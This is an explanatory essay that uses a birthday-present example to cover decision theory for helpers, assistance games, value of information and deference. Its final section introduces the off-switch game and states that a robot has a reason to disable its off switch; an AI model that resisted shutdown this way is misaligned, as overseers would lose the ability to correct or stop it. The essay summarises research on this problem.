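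Buchak thinks reasonable people can weigh risks differently in their own lives, so a helper needs to know which attitude to risk to use for someone else. She imagines an acquaintance with a sore shoulder. If he has a muscle spasm, heat will bring great relief, but if he has pulled a muscle, it will cause intense pain. Ice is safer because it does nothing for a spasm and helps a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks he could reasonably choose either for himself, but that you should give him ice if the two injuries are equally likely and you don't know how he feels about risk. Her general principle is to use the recipient's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable one.

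Buchak's reason is that the helper owes an explanation whenever another choice would have turned out better, and owes a stronger one when the recipient ends up badly off. For example, "It might have been a spasm" is a weak explanation to give someone in agony. But a recipient who ends up fairly well off can also ask why the helper passed up something better, so Buchak doesn't go as far as maximin.

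A survey of the debate, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), objects that she does not explain why recipients could fault a helper for taking too much risk on their behalf but not for taking too little. Her remarks about explanations address this asymmetry but come close to restating it. The survey also cites the philosopher Hecht, who argues that gambling for someone else can be permissible if it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life that they would not otherwise have. Ordinary behaviour does not settle the matter either. In a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, people choosing for someone else were more cautious than when choosing for themselves in some contexts and less cautious in others.

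Some critics focus on Buchak's use of the principle for whole societies. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that her method can recommend choices contrary to the preferences of every rational individual involved. Mogensen objects to using it for decisions about future generations. Neither objection matters much for a single present. Buchak (2026) again connects risky choices for one person with the sharing of benefits among many in the abstract of a talk.

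For the birthday present, there is a simpler reason not to add caution to the calculation, which is that the numbers in the table already reflect the friend's attitude to risk. A painter is as happy with the voucher as with a 40 per cent chance of the paint set, and if she disliked gambles more, the voucher's number would be higher. A helper who took the numbers from her choices among gambles and then squared the probabilities would count her caution twice. Buchak's principle has the same result here, since under it he should use his friend's own attitude to risk when he knows it. Extra weights make sense only if the numbers measure how much she would like each present and not how she feels about risk.

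Buchak also limits the principle to attitudes to risk. If you don't know whether an acquaintance prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, she thinks no default applies and you may as well pick arbitrarily or go by what most people like. The helper is also unsure about taste, but an arbitrary pick is fine for ice cream because a wrong flavour does little harm, as in the version of the table where a wrong present is worth 2. If one of the flavours might make the acquaintance ill, picking arbitrarily would be unwise, and the expected values would already reflect this.

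### Uncertainty and learning

In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen (2023) suggests that how conservatively a Bayesian agent acts when it is unsure of its utility function depends on how much it expects to learn. Such an agent revises its credences by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Like Yudkowsky, he notes that it will simply follow the averaged utility function if it expects to learn nothing more. He therefore argues that many people are slightly wrong to expect an agent to act conservatively until it has a better idea of its utility function.

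*Entropy* is a standard measure of how uncertain an agent is now, and *expected information gain* is a standard measure of how far it expects its credences to change. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the helper's entropy is about 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If he is posting the present abroad and will never hear from his friend again, his expected information gain is zero. If his friend's sister is going to tell him tomorrow whether his friend paints or runs, it is 0.97 bits. He is equally uncertain in both cases, but he has a reason to wait before buying only in the second.

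This is right about waiting, but it doesn't cover every kind of caution. The helper who expects to learn nothing still buys the voucher, because it has the highest expected value given his current credences. And if he expects to learn more after the purchase, when a gift receipt still allows an exchange, that makes him bolder. Expected learning gives him a reason to hold back only from steps that he couldn't undo once he knew more.

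Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the vase experiments, agreed with michaelcohen in the comments that uncertainty matters only while there is more to learn. He still uses the term "utility uncertainty" because it describes the change a programmer makes, replacing a single reward function with a probability distribution over several.

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot that carries coffee for someone who can push its arm onto a better path. When she pushes it away from her laptop, it becomes confident that she wants it to avoid the laptop but stays unsure about the table nearby. While she is willing to correct it, the robot can seek out situations in which a correction would teach it most. Once she stops, it can't rely on further corrections to resolve its uncertainty about the table, so Losey and O'Malley give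 it a separate rule to avoid whatever it is most unsure about. Under that rule, it keeps away from the table.

Without a rule like that, caution that comes from expected learning will fade. michaelcohen believes an agent's expected information gain usually drops towards zero quite fast, though Shah pointed out that the theorem he cited shows only that it gets there eventually. By then, he wrote, the agent would need to understand the true utility function pretty well, and perhaps have enough evidence to identify the best course of action. Shah thought this last requirement was too much to ask. He would be content with a household robot that never worked out the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleaned his house fairly regularly.

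## Inferring wants from behaviour

So far we have assumed that the helper has a credence of 0.6 that his friend paints. In practice he would get this credence mostly from watching her. Suppose she is invited to an exhibition of paintings and a race on the same free Saturday before her birthday, and she picks the exhibition. This is some evidence that she paints, although runners go to exhibitions too. How much it should change his credence depends on how reliably her choices follow her wants.

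### From an outing to a present

In the *noisy-choice model*, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to

exp(β × utility)

Here exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably she picks what she likes best. If β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking her favourite. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

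Suppose the outing she likes is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. A painter then picks the exhibition with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and a runner picks it with probability 1/(e + 1), or about 0.27. Bayes' rule tells the helper to multiply his credence in each candidate by the probability that she would have done what she did, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. His new credence that she paints is

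(0.6 × 0.73) / (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27) ≈ 0.80

The expected value of the paint set rises from 3.6 to about 6.8, well above the voucher's 4. If she had picked the race, his credence that she paints would have dropped to about 0.356, and the expected value of the shoes would have been about 4.3, slightly above the voucher's.

After the exhibition, he doesn't need to know β precisely, because any value above about 0.1 makes the paint set the best choice. But he can't tell from her choices whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully, because only the product of β and the strength of her wants appears in the formula.

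A second exhibition would raise his credence to about 0.92, but only if it was a separate choice. If she had bought one ticket for both, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

### When she knows he is watching

Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning, from what someone does back to what she wants, *inverse reinforcement learning*. The standard form assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to make her coffee should show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate, instead of just making a cup as efficiently as possible while it watches.

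Their alternative is the assistance game that Russell, one of the four researchers, later recommended. The person and the robot both know the robot's starting credences, each sees what the other does, and the person's utility function determines the score for both. She therefore gains by teaching the robot what she wants, and the robot gains by learning it, although nobody has given either of them teaching or learning as a goal.

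In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that she probably much prefers staples and makes 90 more, which leaves her with 92 staples worth about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is worth 51. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

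Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid on which some places were worth more than others. The robot then had to find its own way from a random starting point. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of wants, the robot did better after routes designed to teach it than after routes that collected the most value. In the case they illustrate, the value-collecting route went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β. If the robot assumes the person chooses at random, it learns nothing from the route, and if it assumes the person chooses perfectly, many different sets of wants predict the same route.

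Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate how much the second problem can limit a helper. Suppose a painter would enjoy only the exhibition but a runner would enjoy both outings equally. If they choose perfectly, the painter always goes to the exhibition and the runner goes half the time. Seeing his friend at the exhibition raises the helper's credence that the friend is a painter from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and assuming a higher β will not raise it further.

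In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape, an L, could have its next block at the side or on top. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the L, it will finish the L whatever she does.

She can show the robot what she wants if it assumes that she is choosing her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would then put her block on top to avoid confusion, so someone who puts it at the side must want the other shape. Likewise, a runner who knew that the helper was looking for clues would go to the race, so the helper could be sure that a friend who went to the exhibition was a painter.

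Some researchers doubt that a helper should read behaviour this way, because the person may not be trying to teach. If the friend doesn't know he is watching, he will be certain that she paints even though there is a one in four chance that she runs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot still does better by reading behaviour this way, because it responds more strongly to what the person does and so gives them more control over the outcome. That is a good reason when the person can see a mistake coming and act again, but a weaker one for a present, which the friend doesn't see until he has bought it.

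Working out the best strategies is also hard, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the calculation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. This let them solve larger games, in which the person still taught the robot. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient methods for pairs who play repeatedly and must learn their strategies as they go. These methods approach at least 63 per cent of the value of the best joint strategy, and guaranteeing a larger share is provably computationally intractable.

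### A helper in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games usually had only around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that only she can see, and an assistant helps her build it while having to work out what it is. The pair gain a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose one for each mistake.

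PPO, a standard training method, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned not to place any, like a helper who brings no present for fear of bringing the wrong one. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

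Working with a simulated player, this assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent and saved the player only about four actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others. The study was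 small, and the players had an exact plan to follow, while few people have an exact plan for what they want.

The researchers also compared eight simulated players for training assistants, and the results count against the noisy-choice model. Two of the eight simply pursued the goal, one of them with noise much like the model's. They finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with other simulated players. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of recorded human games. So a helper can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still do badly if he is wrong about how people choose.

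### Wants and mistakes

The helper can't learn both what his friend wants and how she chooses from her behaviour alone, however long he watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by combining a set of wants with a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of a person's biases and errors. Any set of wants fits any behaviour if the planner is suitably odd.

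A friend who spends every Saturday at exhibitions may love painting and choose well. But she may love running and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or have no wants at all and go out of habit. In the noisy-choice model, a runner who does the opposite of what she wants has a negative β. If the helper assumes that β is −1, seeing his friend at the exhibition lowers his credence that she paints to about 0.356, and he should buy the shoes. Reversing the signs of both β and her utilities leaves their product the same, so he could never tell from her behaviour whether she loves painting and chooses well or loves running and does the opposite of what she wants.

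He cannot work out what his friend wants just by preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the perverse runner is barely longer than the one for the sensible painter, because it adds only two minus signs. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the friend's only want is to do whatever she in fact does.

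A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the details of her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation was the shortest.

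In their poker example, a woman holds a very strong hand against a man called Bob, who can beat it only with one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. She can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to put him in a good mood by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the cards. The two explanations assign her opposite wants in this hand and opposite beliefs, yet both predict the call, and neither requires a perverse planner.

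Armstrong and Mindermann add in a footnote that, in practice, we could probably tell what she wanted by watching her in other situations, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. But we would be relying on assumptions about what sensible people do that we hadn't learned from her behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they think a few simple ones might be enough for the inference to work. People routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

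de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, shows how prior knowledge helps. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably made a mistake. This doesn't refute the proof, because the observer must have learned about Ben's tastes by interpreting something else that Ben said or did. But a helper buying a present doesn't have to start from nothing. He can assume that his friend mostly goes to things she enjoys, and he would be strange not to.

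De Font-Reaulx also points out that people infer wants from other wants. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values their health. This helps in choosing presents because a friend may never have had the chance to show what she thinks of most things in the shop. If the helper knows that she hates clutter and has just moved into a tiny flat, he can guess that she wouldn't want a large easel, even if he has never seen her refuse one.

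### How well givers guess

*The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993) gives some evidence of how well people do this with real presents. Waldfogel surveyed Yale students about their holiday gifts. In his first survey, 86 students estimated that their gifts had cost the givers $438 on average, but said they would have paid only $313 for them. In the second, 58 students stated the smallest amount of cash they would have accepted instead of each gift. By this measure, presents other than cash and gift certificates were worth about 84 per cent of their estimated cost on average. Waldfogel told students in both surveys to ignore sentimental value.

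In the second survey, the results varied with who had given the present:

| Giver | Value as a share of estimated cost | Share of gifts given as cash or certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 99% | 6% |
| Partner | 92% | 0% |
| Parent | 87% | 10% |
| Sibling | 86% | 6% |
| Aunt or uncle | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparent | 63% | 42% |

The figure for partners comes from only eight presents, and the one for friends is imprecise. But grandparents, aunts and uncles clearly did worse than parents and siblings, and they were also the most likely to give cash, which suggests that givers who guess badly have some idea that they do. Waldfogel had predicted this pattern from a model much like the birthday table, in which a giver who is unsure how much the recipient will value a present gives cash if that has a higher expected utility.

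Other economists disputed the size of the loss and whether there was one at all. Principe and Eisenhauer (2009) review the argument in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*. Solnick and Hemenway asked staff and graduate students at Harvard, along with members of the public, how much money would have made them "equally happy", and found that gifts were worth 214 per cent of their estimated cost on average. The median was only 111 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015), so a few treasured presents probably account for much of the high average. Waldfogel objected that people who had to choose three gifts to report would think of their favourites. Ruffle and Tykocinski later found that the words "equally happy" drew higher valuations than Waldfogel's question about being indifferent between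 the gift and cash.

List and Shogren avoided hypothetical questions by offering 36 students real money for their gifts in an auction. The estimated value of the gifts was between 121 and 135 per cent of their cost. This may still overstate how well the givers had chosen, because people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

All these studies relied on recipients to guess what their presents had cost. Principe and Eisenhauer had 105 students find out the actual prices, and the guesses were almost exactly right on average. They found that presents were worth about 7 per cent less to recipients than their price. *The Psychology of Holiday Gift Giving*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes work by Barbara Mellers and two colleagues, who also counted sentimental value and found no overall loss.

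The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the question asked, and none of these figures measures how often givers choose the best present they could have. A painter might value a scarf at nearly its full price and still have much preferred paints. Principe and Eisenhauer also found that gift cards lost about 14 per cent of their value, twice as much as ordinary presents. Their sample included only 32 gift cards, but a helper who considers a voucher the safe choice should still check that his friend likes the shop.

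## When asking is worth its cost

The helper could spend months inferring his friend's tastes from her outings, or he could ask her. Asking usually has a downside, even if it only spoils the surprise, so he needs some idea of how much her answer would help. The *value of information* is how much the expected value of his best choice would rise if he learned something before choosing.

### What an answer is worth

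Suppose his friend would answer truthfully. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance she will say she paints, in which case he will buy the paint set, and a 0.4 chance she will say she runs, in which case he will buy the shoes. Either way she gets a present worth 10, so the expected value of asking first is 10. Without asking, his best choice is the voucher, which has a value of 4, so her answer is worth 6.

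If asking spoils the surprise and takes 2 points off any present, he still gets 8, twice the value of the voucher. He should keep quiet only if spoiling the surprise would take off more than 6 points. She might also tell him that anything would be lovely. If she is equally likely to say this whichever hobby she has, the value of asking is 6 multiplied by the chance that she gives a real answer. If the spoiled surprise takes off 2 points, he should ask as long as that chance is better than one in three.

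He could ask her sister instead, who is right 80 per cent of the time. There is a 0.56 chance that the sister says "painter" (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), which would raise his credence that his friend paints to 0.86 and make the paint set worth about 7.7. If the sister says "runner", his credence that his friend runs rises to 0.73, and the shoes are worth about 5.6. Both figures are above 4, so he should follow the hint whatever it is, and he will be right 80 per cent of the time:

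0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8

The hint is therefore worth 2.8, and it doesn't spoil the surprise. If spoiling the surprise lowers the present's value by 2, he still does better by asking his friend. If it lowers the value by 3, he should ask the sister first, then buy the paint set if she says "painter" and check with his friend if she says "runner", since checking then gives him 7 instead of 5.6. This plan is worth about 7.4, compared with 7 for going straight to his friend.

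A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the helper does. If the sister were right only 52 per cent of the time, hearing "painter" would raise his credence to about 0.62. The paint set becomes the better choice only above 0.625, so he would buy the voucher whatever she said. Even the more reliable sister's hint is worth nothing if he can ask his friend at a cost of 2, because he should ask his friend whichever answer the sister gives.

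The value of an answer also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong present were worth 2 instead of −6, buying the paint set without asking would have an expected value of 6.8, so a truthful answer would add only 3.2. With the gift receipt, the paint set's expected value is 8.8, and the answer adds 1.2. That is less than the value lost by spoiling the surprise, so a helper with a receipt shouldn't ask.

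### Why free information cannot hurt

In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's best choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a note that the philosopher Frank Ramsey left unpublished. Ramsey's note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), gives a version of the proof in two manuscript pages from the 1920s.

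The proof relies on the fact that, after hearing the hint, the helper can still buy whatever he would have bought without it. If the hint makes another present look better by his new credences, he can switch to it. Otherwise, he buys what he would have bought anyway.

For this to work, the hint itself must not lower the average value of any present. It doesn't, provided he uses Bayes' rule. The paint set is worth about 7.7 after "painter" and −1.6 after "runner", and weighting these by 0.56 and 0.44 gives 3.6, exactly what it was worth before. The gain comes entirely from being able to buy something else after "runner". In symbols, with e(k) for the possible answers and a for the possible presents,

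Σₖ P(e(k)) × maxₐ E[u | a, e(k)] ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(e(k)) × E[u | a, e(k)]

On the left, he picks the best present for each answer, and on the right, he picks a single present for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. If it can choose the best tax system for each American state separately, the total can't be lower than under the best single system for the whole country.

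Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the expected value is strictly higher if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. The gain is only on average. The sister is wrong one time in five, and the helper who trusted her then ends up with a present worth −6 when he could have had the voucher. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that only makes something more probable, such as a glimpse of what might have been paint on the friend's sleeve.

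The proof assumes that the helper revises his credences by Bayes' rule, that he then picks the option with the highest expected value, and that getting the information changes nothing else. Skyrms points out that the helper must also expect to revise and choose in this way. A compulsive loser who interprets the evidence correctly and then always picks the worst option would be better off without it. A helper who knows that any hint will make him panic and buy a bad present would also be better off without the hint.

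Skyrms illustrates the last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online note, has an example closer to the birthday present. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. If she read a plot summary before choosing, she would know who the villain was and would prefer the biography, so she is right to refuse the summary even if it is free.

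A surprise is spoiled when the recipient learns that the helper asked what she wants. The helper's knowing the answer does no harm, so he can safely take a hint from the sister, as long as the sister keeps it secret.

One could say that the information in these examples isn't really free, as Good's theorem requires. Ahmed and Salow agree that information isn't free if getting it takes money or time or means missing opportunities, but they think the theorem may fail even for free information. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. For 60 cents, he can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and a winning bet returns a dollar. Without looking, he should refuse both bets, because each has a one in two chance of winning. If he looks when the hand is at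 53, he can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so he bets on even and loses. He loses in the same way wherever the hand is.

The example depends on some disputed claims about perception. He must be unable to tell exactly what his evidence is, or he could work out that only a hand at 53 would have left him with those three positions. He must also treat the three as about equally likely, because if he were 80 per cent sure of the middle one, he would bet correctly and looking would help. It is hard to think of a hint about a present that would mislead a helper this systematically without the helper noticing, so Good's result seems to hold for the helper.

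### Learning by giving

Sometimes the only way to find out what someone likes is to give her something and see how she reacts. Suppose the helper will buy presents for two birthdays, his friend's hobby won't change, and her reaction to a paint set will show whether she paints. Giving her the paint set this year has an expected value of 3.6, and next year he can give her the right present, worth 10, for a total of 13.6. If he learns nothing from giving a voucher, two vouchers are worth only 8.

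For a single birthday he should buy the voucher, but for two he should start with the paint set, the riskier present. He gives up 0.4 this year to gain 6 next year. The paint set would still be the better start if he were more uncertain. At even odds it is worth only 2 this year, but the total for both birthdays is still 12. Expecting to learn more, which was earlier a reason not to have the paint box engraved, is here a reason to take a chance, because the worst that can happen is one disappointing birthday. The risk is greater for a doctor who tries an unknown drug to find out whether it cures or kills, because the patient might die before the knowledge could help them.

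The experiment works only if the friend lets her feelings show. Suppose a painter would always show delight and a runner would sometimes fake it. If a runner always faked it, the helper would learn nothing, and the plan would be worth 3.6 + 4 = 7.6, less than giving two vouchers. The plan is better than two vouchers if the chance that a runner would show her disappointment is more than one in eight.

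He may also be able to learn the same thing more safely. If she is likely to show him the book she buys with the voucher, and it will be either a guide to watercolours or a marathon training plan, starting with the voucher is worth 4 + 10 = 14, slightly more than starting with the paint set. Asking her this year would be worth even more, 8 + 10 = 18. The paint set makes sense as an experiment mainly when he can't ask her or wouldn't believe her answer.

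### When people ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people ask questions when a calculation like the helper's would favor asking. In their first experiment, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. Participants learned either that customers were equally likely to want either category or that customers almost certainly wanted a particular one. They could list all the drinks, list one category, or ask what the customer was looking for.

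With the longer menu, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. The effect was 1.58 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.75 to 2.48. With the shorter menu, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked. They listed all the drinks more often instead, which is sensible when there are only four.

The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, which is how far someone's best available action falls short, on average, of what they could achieve with full information. For the voucher this is 6, the same as the value of a truthful answer, and the two are always equal. In the model, the probability of asking is

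1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

Here c is the level of regret at which someone is as likely to ask as not, and τ measures how sharply the probability of asking rises around that level. A short answer is worth 1 if it suits the customer and 0 if it doesn't, while a full list is worth 1 minus the trouble of giving it. That trouble, estimated by fitting the model to the replies, is about 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. With the average estimates of τ (3.6) and c (0.18), the formula gives about a 62 per cent chance of asking when the menu is long and the customer's wishes are unclear, and 49 per cent when they are fairly clear. With the short menu it gives 44 per cent in both cases, because listing everything is the best answer either way and is never much worse than a short answer that suits the customer.

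Versions of the model that left out either the uncertainty or the trouble of listing everything predicted the replies less accurately than the full model. The full model matched how often people asked, but it did not reproduce some other patterns, such as a tendency to pick whichever category the story had mentioned last.

In the second experiment, 120 participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take various actions in response to a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three closed cabinets. In some stories a mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The researchers excluded two participants for failing attention checks.

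Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. This doesn't quite fit the value of information. A random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, so the answer should be worth a third more with three. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people ask once their uncertainty passes a threshold. This would be a reasonable shortcut when asking takes little effort, since the answer is then worth the effort whether there are two cabinets or three.

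When a mistake would do more damage, participants rated asking only about 4.5 points higher, which seems like a small increase when the mistake involves a sledgehammer. They didn't have to live with the results, and might have responded more strongly if the doors had really been broken. The researchers also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask, so the experiments can't show whether people weigh that burden correctly.

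### A robot that can act, ask or learn

A helper may know what someone wants but be unable to provide it. If his friend wants a hand-knitted scarf and he can't knit, asking her more questions won't help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a robot arm that distinguishes this problem from not knowing what the person wants. For example, the arm can't tell which hole someone means by "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" if they haven't said which hand is dominant.

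The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts how each would turn out. An AI model that handles both images and text describes the outcomes in words and estimates how likely each is to be what the person meant, with "none of the above" as a further option. These models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers used a technique called *conformal prediction*. They set a cut-off from 80 example situations so that the options above it would include all the right ones at least 85 per cent of the time.

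If only one movement is above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If more than one option is above the cut-off, it asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks someone to steer the arm by remote control and learns from the correction.

When a robot was putting a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in about 6 per cent of its steps. The figure was 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. When the robot was inserting a block into a hole, the three figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent.

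In these comparisons, a question counts as a single step of intervention, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering the arm. That is probably fair in a laboratory, but the robot doesn't weigh the burden of a question against what it would gain from the answer. It asks whenever two options remain plausible, however little depends on the choice. A helper who followed the same rule would question his friend about her hobbies even if she could easily exchange the present. He would also use the same cut-off for deciding when to ask, whether a mistake would leave someone with unwanted shoes or kill a patient.

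### Whether recipients mind

The figure of 2 for the harm of a spoiled surprise is the helper's own guess. In five studies, Gino and Flynn (2011, *Give them what they want*) found that recipients appreciated presents they had requested more than ones they hadn't, while givers expected them to appreciate both equally.

In the first study described in *The psychology of gift giving* (Jarrett, 2011), nearly 200 people remembered giving or receiving wedding presents. In the second, 160 imagined giving or receiving a birthday present, and in the third, 90 took part in a real exchange. According to Rigoglioso (2011), recipients in the exchange made an Amazon wish list of ten products costing $20 to $30, and some givers chose from the list while others thought of something themselves. Recipients found the presents from the list more thoughtful and personal. Givers judged better in a fourth study,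 in which the recipient asked for one particular thing. In the last, with 107 students, recipients said they would appreciate money even more than something they had requested, but givers expected the opposite.

This suggests that givers overestimate how much recipients care about surprise, but it doesn't show that surprise is worth nothing. A requested present suits the recipient better and surprises her less, so if recipients prefer it overall, the better fit must outweigh any lost surprise. The same is true in the birthday example, where the helper gains 6 from the better fit and loses 2 from the lost surprise. Adding a bonus for requested presents on top of the 6 would count the better fit twice.

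The recipients had also volunteered their wishes, so the studies don't measure how people feel about being asked. Flynn told Stanford Magazine that the results mean a giver who receives a specific request should probably listen to it, not that people should request presents. A helper who asks could ask for a list, which preserves some surprise because his friend won't know which item he will choose.

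The data warrant some caution. Amabile and Kaplan's (2022) *Report of Inquiry Committee Concerning Allegations against Dr. Francesca Gino*, written for Harvard Business School, examines four allegations of research misconduct related to Gino's work. The publications at issue include papers from 2015 and 2020 on other subjects. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, lists her as having collected the data for all five gift studies, though it posts the co-authors' answers without checking them. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the gift studies, but the same result in data collected by someone else would be reassuring.

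### The other costs of a question

A question can spoil the surprise, and it also interrupts the recipient. The interruption annoys her about as much whether the decision is large or small. If the helper were choosing biscuits for her, and every value in the table were a tenth as large, her answer would be worth 0.6. A phone call that annoyed her by 1 point would then be a mistake, although the same call about the birthday present would be well worth making. The annoyance also adds up, so a helper who rings about the present, the wrapping paper and the card may lose most of what he gained from the first call.

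She also has to think of an answer. "Do you paint or run?" takes her a second, but "What would you like?" can leave her to choose the present herself, which is part of what he was supposed to do for her. Since he is trying to please her, her effort belongs in the calculation even if his own doesn't. He can often reduce her effort by doing some work before he asks, such as narrowing the choice to two presents.

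A question can also reveal something about the person who asks it. Tsvilodub and colleagues mention that someone may look incompetent to a superior by asking for clarification. Similarly, if a friend of ten years asks whether she paints, she learns that he has never noticed. But asking can also make a good impression. Many Co-Authors lists a 2017 paper subtitled "Question-asking increases liking" as one for which other authors collected the data. The effect probably depends on what the helper should already know. Asking which brand of paint she prefers shows that he has been paying attention, and that may be worth more than the surprise the question spoils.

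Finally, once he has asked, she will expect him to act on the answer. If she says she would love a paint set and he then finds that it costs too much, the voucher will be worth less than 4 to her, because she will compare it with the present she thought she was getting. Good's proof assumes that every option is worth as much after the question as before, so it doesn't cover this case. The helper should find out what he can afford before he asks.

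## Letting the other person refuse

When the helper asks his friend what she likes, he still makes the decision. He could instead choose a present and let her turn it down, for example by holding up the paint set in the shop and offering to buy it. This is *deference*, in which the helper proposes something and the recipient makes the final decision whether to accept it. The gift receipt was one form of deference because it let her undo his choice.

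### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would defer to a person who can switch it off, leaving the switch alone. A robot with almost any task has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

The model is a simple assistance game, so the robot aims to do what is best for the person without knowing exactly what she wants. It can switch itself off, tell her its plan and wait, or act without giving her a chance to stop it. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

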